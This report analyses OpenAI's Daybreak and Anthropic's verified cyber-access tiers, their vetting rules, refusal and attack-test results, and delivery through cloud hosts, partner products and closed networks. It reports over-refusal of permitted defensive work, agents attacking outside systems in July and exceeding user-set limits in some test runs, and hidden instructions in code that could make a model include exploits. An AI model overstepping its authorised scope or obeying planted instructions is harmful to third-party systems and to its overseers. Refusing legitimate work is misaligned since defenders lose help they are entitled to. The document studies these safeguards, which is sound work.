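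The first new model in this tier was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that refuses fewer requests and has extra training in finding zero-day vulnerabilities and combining exploits. In OpenAI's tests, it beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding serious flaws in current open-source software. But it scored lower than Sol on a test that included writing vulnerability reports. OpenAI says this is because the model's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Sol also did better on a harder test of browser exploits with the usual limit of 300 turns. A team with Red access may still want Sol for some jobs.

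Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier, subject to identity checks and legal attestations. OpenAI did not announce a target review time. It also did not list accepted qualifications, so a rejected applicant would have little idea what to improve. It did not publish a separate list of blocked activities for each tier. In May, OpenAI had still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, and techniques for hiding in a network or keeping access to it.

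### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's tiers all include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but apply different safeguards, whereas OpenAI's higher tier offers a different model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, and assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, and development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
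| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the applicant's security work | Proof of testing experience, which varies by type of organisation | Proof of authority to test these systems and an account of what the applicant can't do with Red Team Access |
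| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None; Anthropic reviews each application with the US government |
| What stays blocked | Most multistage attacks, judging by Anthropic's test | Ransomware deployment, damage to physical systems and penetration tests of high-risk safety systems | The fewest activities |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

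For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for different evidence from each type of applicant:

- A **security firm** needs one proof in its own name. This can be the authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, or a testing accreditation.
- A **smaller firm** without any of these must have been in business for at least a year and have public information about its testing services. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security and some evidence of recent client work.
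- An **in-house red team** must show that its employer has a security programme, for example with a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must name its leader and show its skill through certificates, published work or a test report with the sensitive details removed.
- A **government red team** provides the same information about its leader and skills but doesn't have to document a wider security programme.

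Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. Such evidence is much better than an applicant's own description. But most of it shows competence, and a skilled tester may still be dishonest. The CVE credit is probably the weakest proof, because AI models have made it easier to find flaws worth reporting. A firm could earn a credit using a public model, then use that credit to help it get access to a more permissive model.

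Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for Defense Access receive it while they wait. Anyone Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

Help Net Security reported that existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. This let them keep permissions their work may have depended on. But several original partners make browsers, operating systems or network equipment, and may not test power grids or flight systems. A new applicant doing the same work would have to explain why Red Team Access wasn't enough.

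### The water utility's tier

The hypothetical water utility belongs in Defense Access, which covers both its malware analysis and its test of the controller flaw. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, lists operators of critical infrastructure "of any size" as eligible, including municipal utilities and regional hospitals.

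The utility would have trouble qualifying for Red Team Access unless it had a testing team with certificates or published work. It also has no need for Specialized Access, and Anthropic says operating critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify an organisation for that tier.

Under OpenAI's tiers, the malware analysis would fit Daybreak Blue, but confirming the flaw with an exploit would probably require Daybreak Red, the highest tier. The same bench test falls into Anthropic's lowest tier.

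Even with Defense Access, the utility might find some of its permitted work blocked. Anthropic warns that its safeguards still do this, and a classifier can't determine from exploit code for an industrial controller that the device is on a test bench. The utility could then hire a testing firm that had Red Team Access and separate approval to work for customers. It would need such a firm anyway to find out whether an intruder could get from its office network to the treatment works. The firm could test the office systems, but Anthropic would still block attempts to damage the pumps.

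### OpenAI's refusal test

OpenAI wanted to know how often each model would answer requests for advanced security work. It published four results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

According to OpenAI, the test requests involved developing chains of exploits, bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a system and "other advanced cybersecurity scenarios". OpenAI recommends Red for most of this work, so the 2.0 percent figure is very weak evidence of how well Daybreak Blue handles malware analysis or code review. Some press accounts made the test sound much broader. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described the requests as those that defenders usually make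 when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities, which would make Blue almost useless if it were true.

The small difference between 1.5 and 2.0 percent shows that Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests, even when Blue removed the separate screening. OpenAI had to retrain the model to change that. GPT-5.5-Cyber had already received some of this training, but researchers complained that it still refused too often.

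In one example, the user asks for a Mac program that gets past the Keychain, where Apple computers store passwords and encryption keys, and decrypts the Chrome browser's saved cookies. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them may not need a password. A red team might build such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused.

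The request included no proof of permission, as in OpenAI's website example from May, so protection had to come from the account checks.

The Next Web correctly describes the result as a refusal rate, because OpenAI measured how often the models responded, not whether their code worked. OpenAI didn't say how many requests it used, so outsiders can't calculate how precise the percentages are.

### Anthropic's attack test

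Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Claude Opus 5.5 tried 10 challenges five times each, for 50 trials per setting. The intervals below are approximate and treat every trial as independent.

| Setting | Trials blocked | Trials completed | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0 to 7% |
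| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 (8%) | 3 to 19% |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 (68%) | 54 to 79% |

With no safeguards, Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6 percent of the time. ETV Bharat treats this as the result for Specialized Access. Anthropic must have run or scored that test differently, because 67.6 percent of 50 trials is 33.8, which is not a whole number.

The intervals are too narrow because five attempts at one challenge are not five independent pieces of evidence. The model will probably succeed in all five if it is good at the technique the challenge requires, and fail in all five if the technique is beyond it. If all five attempts at every challenge ended the same way, the 50 trials would contain only as much information as 10, and the intervals would widen to about 1 to 38 percent for Defense Access and 38 to 88 percent for Red Team Access. The actual results were less uniform,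 since neither success count (4 and 34) is a multiple of five, so reasonable intervals lie somewhere in between.

The gap between 4 and 34 is large enough that the two settings almost certainly differ. But the test is much too small to show that Red Team Access has no effect on the model's success rate.

For Defense Access, a block was usually the right result, because the tier doesn't permit penetration testing. The safeguards failed to stop four attacks, and the model completed all four. Anthropic counted a trial as blocked whenever the safeguards intervened, even if late. A block at the first step leaves the attacker with very little, but if the model has already found a weakness and written an exploit, the attacker may be able to complete the attack alone.

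Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57 percent chance of completing at least one attack. Real attempts are less independent, and repeated blocks should trigger alerts in the developer's monitoring systems.

The safeguards blocked nothing under Red Team Access. Anthropic says this tier still blocks ransomware deployment and damage to physical systems, so the 10 challenges probably included little or none of that work. The result shows that approved testers can carry out the kind of attack in these challenges without interruption, but not whether the tier's remaining blocks work.

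Later results suggest that Anthropic's safeguards matter at least as much as its choice of which models to restrict. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent on CyScenarioBench, slightly below Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Opus 5.5 is publicly available, so anyone who found a reliable way around its safeguards would have roughly the same ability on these tasks as an approved Mythos 5.1 user. Mythos 5.2 moved ahead again with 76.3 percent.

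Defenders also pay less for Mythos than the first Glasswing members did after their credits ran out. Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for every million tokens a customer sends and $40 for every million the model produces, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

### Errors the tests couldn't reveal

Neither company measured how often its safeguards wrongly block defensive work. To find out, each would need to run a large set of ordinary defensive tasks under every tier, much as Campbell and colleagues did with prompts from a student competition. The main evidence for now is complaints from users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from leading models. In November, some researchers said the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight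 models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

That complaint is convincing for exploit developers who can't get access to Daybreak Red, because Sol refuses almost all the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. It is harder to judge for people who analyse malware or review code.

The tests also don't measure whether reviewers assign users to the right tier. If Anthropic gave Red Team Access to 500 organisations and wrongly approved five of them, each of the five would have a model that completed 34 of 50 attacks without a single block. Reviewers can also wrongly reject a skilled small firm because it lacks the right certificates.

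An approved user determined to misuse a model is a harder test of its safeguards than a fixed set of challenges, because the user can adapt when the safeguards block a request. In the most permissive tiers, the safeguards may not block the user's requests at all.

Independent evidence on the tiers is scarce. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that Anthropic's results come from its own evaluation rather than an independent audit, and TechRadar said it could not verify OpenAI's figures. Outside testing seems practical, since OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and UK government evaluators in April. Evaluators could try the same defensive and offensive tasks from an account in each tier, then report how often the safeguards blocked permitted work and allowed prohibited work.

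### Limits on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were below "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed their successor, GPT-6 Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and restricted its advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This could slow down an attacker who keeps probing the safeguards, but it could also affect honest defenders outside Daybreak. OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol, including in longer sessions, and that internal and external testers tried to break its safeguards.

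On 5 November, OpenAI released a version of Astra for security work, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI rated this model Critical too. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could make attacks much worse in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Approval for Red in August therefore didn't guarantee immediate access to the strongest model in November.

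International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI now monitors cyber tasks separately, checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services. The authorisation check could help in the Keychain example, where the request alone didn't show whether the work was legitimate. Its value depends on how much OpenAI knows about what each user has permission to test. The infrastructure limits are sensible, but they could hinder the water utility's bench test, which involves the same kind of controller that an attacker would target.

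OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that users set, after the company's agents attacked outside systems in July. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI normally adds, the model exceeded those limits in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The improvement may not hold outside OpenAI's tests. According to The Vanguard USA, the model's training included a simulation of the July incident, so it may do better in situations that resemble its training than in unfamiliar ones.

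The new model is also better at attack work. It scored 48.5 percent on OpenAI's test of turning specified flaws into exploits, while GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 percent. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. It also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

It's unclear how many of the flaws have been fixed. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, while The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities. Mozilla's ratings provide some outside support for the Firefox results, but International Business Times Australia warns that independent verification of OpenAI's claims is limited.

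Comparing restricted models from different companies is also difficult. Anthropic's November page lists CyScenarioBench scores of 61 percent for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, but it also states that each company's score comes from different tasks. Google is competing for security customers too, but the page lists its Gemini 4 Carbon model without a CyScenarioBench score. A defender that could get access to the models would learn more by testing them on its own systems.

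## Sharing through cloud hosts, security products and closed networks, August to December 2026

Many defenders will never test a restricted model on their own systems or deal with its developer. A hospital may prefer to get its models from the cloud host that already runs its servers, and a small manufacturer may see only the model's results, in a security product it subscribes to. These intermediaries can reach far more organisations than a developer could review individually, but they also separate the developer from the people whose systems the model examines.

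### What the developer can't see

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's April warning about customers whose use it couldn't see applied especially to third-party platforms, where OpenAI knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

Suppose a security company serves 1,000 customers through one account with the developer. The developer has verified the security company, but may not know which customer started a scan, whether the code runs on a test machine or in a power station, or whether the customer plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. If one scan looks suspicious, the developer can suspend the account, which cuts off all 1,000 customers, or leave it open and ask the security company to investigate.

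Both developers therefore prohibit members from serving customers without separate approval. OpenAI tells organisations that already handle customer traffic to turn Daybreak on only for internal projects and staff, and Anthropic tells them to keep that traffic in a separate workspace. Anthropic also considers who will ultimately benefit from an applicant's work. In October, it said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because someone might pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

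OpenAI requires API requests for GPT-6 Cyber to come from approved internet addresses, so it learns a little more about the user's environment. This helps stop a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere, but it doesn't identify the person making a request.

### Linking a cloud account to a verified organisation

An organisation that uses Claude through a cloud host must show Anthropic that it controls the cloud account. For an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the process works as follows:

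1. The applicant creates a free Anthropic account and signs in to the company's Verification Portal.
2. It enters its 12-digit AWS account number. It then uses a link or command from the portal to create a "verification role", a set of permissions inside the AWS account.
3. The portal checks the role, which shows that the applicant has administrator rights over the account.
4. The applicant completes the usual identity checks and applies for a tier.
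5. After approval, an administrator returns to the portal and turns on the tier for the linked account.

The process for Google and Microsoft customers is similar, although Microsoft customers must deploy a Claude model before they can link their account. Access to Mythos on these services starts about five business days after approval. An organisation can link up to 10 AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add one later without applying again.

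The link identifies the organisation that controls the account but not the employee who sends a request. The customer's own cloud permissions determine which employees can send requests, so an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may also be able to use the tier.

Some coding tools and other platforms built on Claude offer another route. The platform gives the user a short-lived enrolment link, and the user then applies to Anthropic directly. Anthropic therefore knows who the user is even though the requests pass through another company's software. Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access this way.

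OpenAI's cyber models have been available on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, since 11 August. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), customers must enrol in Daybreak and then ask AWS for access. Bedrock customers may not get the newest model. In November, OpenAI's help page listed GPT-5.6-Cyber as the Daybreak Red model on Bedrock, while approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's own services.

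### Data sharing and the limits on Bedrock

Anthropic's verification programme requires data retention and, by default, human review of automated safety flags. A customer of Google's Agent Platform must accept a safety addendum and then turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company normally has no access to what customers send to or receive from Claude on Bedrock, except with Covered Models such as Fable and Mythos. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived in June, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and responses to Anthropic under its 30-day rule. Data from all earlier models had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* argued that AWS had gone from a neutral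 broker to a "passthrough", though it acknowledged that the requirement came from Anthropic.

AWS now calls that data-sharing setting "legacy". For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic itself for up to 30 days and checks it with automated systems, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. This resolves the complaint about data leaving AWS, but it doesn't provide the human review that Anthropic's verification programme requires.

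In December, Anthropic gave this as its reason for limiting the programme on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption from data retention. Others had to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or ask for an exemption. As a result, the programme's only Bedrock customers were ones whose use Anthropic could not review in the normal way. Anthropic may have considered them trustworthy enough to exempt, but a defender willing to share its data still couldn't join on Bedrock without an exemption.

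It is unclear why AWS couldn't carry out the reviews itself. AWS describes a setting called "aws_review" that lets its own staff inspect content without showing it to the model's developer. That seems to be the missing feature, but it may not have worked with Anthropic's programme yet, or Anthropic may have needed something else. Defenders could instead use a separate service called Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic doesn't list it among the services that a cloud host runs, so customers should check whether their data stays within AWS.

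OpenAI accepted less visibility on Bedrock. According to AWS (2026), customers don't have to share data with OpenAI to use either Daybreak model. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, stores it for up to 30 days and processes it automatically. Customers can also ask for zero data retention. AWS says protections in the chips prevent its operators from reading prompts and responses while the model is running.

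These are good protections for details of an unfixed flaw. But AWS didn't say in its announcement whether OpenAI learns of a flagged request. If it doesn't, OpenAI depends heavily on careful vetting of customers before they get access.

### When customers see only the results

In August, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far fewer ways to misuse it. Anthropic's rules for serving customers follow from this argument:

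| | Managed service | Constrained product | Unconstrained product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the model? | The provider's staff | The provider's software | Possibly the customer |
| What does the customer receive? | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Selected results, never the raw output | Possibly the model's own responses |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to applications | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention | Not yet allowed |

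Providers need separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic aims to review each application in about a week. They must supply a security contact and have a company officer sign off. A provider that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, but within about two months it also allowed constrained products.

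In a **managed service**, a tester on the provider's staff decides what to share with the customer. If the model writes an exploit to confirm a flaw in a customer's website, the tester can describe the flaw and its repair without including the code. The tester may also notice if the customer doesn't own the website. But a detailed report may still help a skilled attacker rebuild the exploit, and a dishonest tester could keep a copy of it. The provider can expand the service only as fast as it can hire people.

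A **constrained product** can serve many more customers because software replaces the reviewer. For example, a code scanner might return only the location of each flaw, its severity and a suggested patch. The customer couldn't ask the model to turn a flaw into an exploit.

The results can still be dangerous, because a patch shows where the flaw is. An attacker could upload a widely used open-source program and receive a list of unfixed flaws in other people's systems. Checking that customers own their code would help, but ownership is hard to establish for software that anyone may copy. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code to make the model include an exploit in its explanation of a flaw. Providers can reduce this risk by limiting the length and format of each result and testing whether the product follows hidden instructions.

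An **unconstrained product** is more useful for investigations because customers could ask the model to explain a finding or pursue a new lead. But the provider would have to do much of the developer's job. It would need to verify each customer, decide which requests to allow and watch for misuse. Anthropic is right to be cautious until providers show that they can do this well.

The hypothetical water utility could use a constrained product to analyse the suspicious program from its office computer. Confirming the flaw in its spare controller would be harder, because someone has to direct the test and respond to the results. If the utility lacked its own access, a managed service would suit it better, and the provider's staff could work with the utility's team at the test bench.

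### The two partner programmes

By June 2026, OpenAI had started its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which let companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In August, OpenAI opened both Daybreak tiers to partners, including consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, the testing firm NCC Group, and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet.

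OpenAI says partners in its programme can build approved capabilities into products with "curated outputs", or have trained staff operate the model and give customers the result. These routes resemble constrained products and managed services respectively, and neither gives customers direct access to the model.

Some partners use the models for narrow jobs. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, Tenable uses them, together with human researchers, to inspect AI agents and their components before customers deploy them. TrendAI uses the models to study published flaws and the code changes in patches so that it can warn customers sooner. Zscaler uses them to reconstruct how an attack could move through a company's systems, and a person approves the repairs.

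Anthropic announced on 21 August that it would bring Mythos 5 into partners' security tools, but it gave no date and named no products. That day it also made the model available to Enterprise customers in Claude Security, its own scanning product. The product gives each finding a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. If a customer then works on a fix interactively, Claude uses a model the customer already has access to, so customers can use Mythos 5 for scans without being able to prompt it.

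OpenAI's programme covers more offensive work than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's partners can use Daybreak Red for penetration tests and red teaming. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access, although a testing firm with a higher tier can apply to run a managed service.

Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about what customers may see. OpenAI describes safeguards such as identity checks, defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, but says they vary with the work, so a customer can't tell from the description which ones apply to a particular product. OpenAI's engineers do help partners build and test their safeguards, which could catch problems that a written rule would miss. Neither company's announcement includes tests of how easily customers could extract dangerous output from a partner's product.

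### Defenders that can't send data out

Partner products may still send a customer's data outside the customer's network, which some defenders can't allow. A military system may have no connection to the internet, and a company's contracts may forbid it to share a client's code. The table compares four ways to run a model for these defenders. One of them, confidential computing, is a protection that a developer could combine with any of the other three, but it changes the answers enough to consider separately.

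| | Who could steal the weights? | Who can read the prompts? | Who can revoke access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in the developer's cloud | An intruder or dishonest employee at the developer | The developer, within its retention and review rules | The developer, immediately |
| Dedicated instance | An intruder or insider at whichever company runs it | That company, unless it uses further protections | That company, and the developer if it keeps control of the service |
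| Isolated copy on the defender's premises | Anyone with enough control over the defender's machines | The defender | Nobody remotely; the developer needs the defender's cooperation |
| Confidential computing | Someone who defeats the hardware or finds a serious flaw in the approved program | The approved program and anyone it sends data to | Whoever controls the keys, once the program needs a new one |

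A **dedicated instance** runs on machines reserved for one customer. This makes it easier to restrict network connections, but it doesn't hide prompts from the operator. If a cloud host runs the instance, the host may hold another copy of the weights that needs protection.

Some government customers can already use generally available Claude models in approved cloud environments. AWS says it was the first cloud provider to get FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Level 4 and 5 authorisations for these models. These are US approvals for handling sensitive but unclassified data. AWS's claim doesn't show that restricted cyber models have the same approvals.

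An **isolated copy** would give the defender the same privacy as running an open-weight model on its own computers, and the defender's work wouldn't stop immediately if the developer's service were shut down. But the developer would lose much of its ability to detect misuse.

AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* reports that Anthropic says it was the first leading AI company to deploy models on classified US government networks. This suggests that a developer can support a closed network for a customer it trusts. The report doesn't mention Mythos or explain who controls the weights, so it is weak evidence that restricted models are available on closed networks.

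By early December, Anthropic listed its own services, cloud hosts and third-party platforms as ways to use its verified tiers, but not copies on customers' premises. OpenAI's November help page described access through ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex, its API and Bedrock. Neither company listed a dedicated instance as a separate option. They may have private arrangements with governments, but most defenders can't plan around options they aren't offered.

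### How confidential computing could help

**Confidential computing**, one of the methods Tetali discusses for private safety monitoring, could protect a model's weights as well as a defender's prompts. Its hardware isolation can keep infrastructure providers and employees from accessing users' prompts, as Sun and Guzzo (2026) describe in *Private AI*.

In a typical design, the defender checks the running program's fingerprint in the hardware's signed report, then sends an encrypted prompt that only the program can open. The developer can check the same report before releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. This lets the developer run its model on a host it doesn't fully trust, and lets the defender use the model without trusting everyone at the developer or the host.

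*OpenPcc* (2026), a technical paper on running language models this way, considers protected hardware far more practical than purely cryptographic methods, one of which can serve a model only after further training. But the paper describes the security of Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify, because Google has released neither the source code nor a copy of the program for inspection. It also criticises an Anthropic white paper for giving only a high-level overview of the company's approach.

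This criticism matters especially for restricted models. Defenders should be able to find out whether the approved program sends their prompts elsewhere, but the developer has reason to keep its classifiers secret so that attackers can't practise against them. An independent auditor could inspect each version of the program and publish its fingerprint.

Privacy can also make incidents harder to manage. Tetali lists incidents among the open challenges for these designs. If an agent attacks the wrong system, investigators need to know what it did, but the hardware may prevent them from seeing the agent's instructions. The defender could keep its own encrypted record to open after an incident, but it would have to protect that record as carefully as the original data.

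Confidential computing fits a connected cloud service better than an isolated copy. If the protected program has to request a new key every day, the developer can revoke access by refusing the next request. A program on a closed network can't make that request. The developer could give it a key with an expiry date, but someone who controls the machine may be able to tamper with its clock. Someone who steals the machine also has more time to look for weaknesses in the hardware.

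These protections were only partly available for restricted models by December. AWS offered its chip-level protection for the Daybreak models, but its announcement didn't mention a signed report that customers could check for themselves. OpenAI was still running early tests of private inference.

A defender on a closed network can still install fixes that its software suppliers develop with restricted models. It may also be able to send out a single file without the related data. For instance, the water utility could share the suspicious program with a security firm but withhold its network plans and staff names. The analysis would be less complete, but the firm might still identify the flaw that the program exploits.

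### One verification for several models

Defenders may want models from more than one developer, since each model can find flaws that the others miss. Amazon Bedrock lets a customer use several companies' models through one cloud account, but OpenAI and Anthropic still decide separately who can use their restricted tiers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside company, Persona, checks the business, and then OpenAI does its own eligibility review. Anthropic has its own portal, evidence requirements and terms.

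Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's application guide mentions accepting the other company's approval or a credential that works across both programmes. But the companies could still use some of the same evidence. OpenAI could check the certificates and registry entries that Anthropic accepts without relying on Anthropic's judgement.

A shared credential would be most useful for facts that rarely differ between developers. An independent body could confirm an organisation's legal identity, examine its security controls and issue a digitally signed record with an expiry date. Each developer could then ask only for the extra evidence it needed. This would save a small security firm from repeating the same checks and let developers spend more time on difficult applications.

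Developers would still have to choose the access tier themselves. The two companies put work such as the water utility's controller test in different tiers, so approval by one shouldn't automatically carry over to the other. Their models and safeguards also change at different times.

A shared credential would also make mistakes more harmful. If a criminal fooled the independent body, several developers might accept the false identity. Developers would need a way to warn each other about a stolen account, but an honest firm would need a chance to appeal before one company's suspicion led every developer to cut it off. An urgent warning could lead to a short suspension, and the developer that raised it could be required to provide evidence within a few days.

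Security vendors already offer a partial solution. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks joined both Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme, so each could apply to both developers and combine the results in one product. Their customers wouldn't have to pass every developer's checks. But the vendor would choose which models to use and what customers could see. A customer that wanted to direct the models itself would still need each developer's approval.
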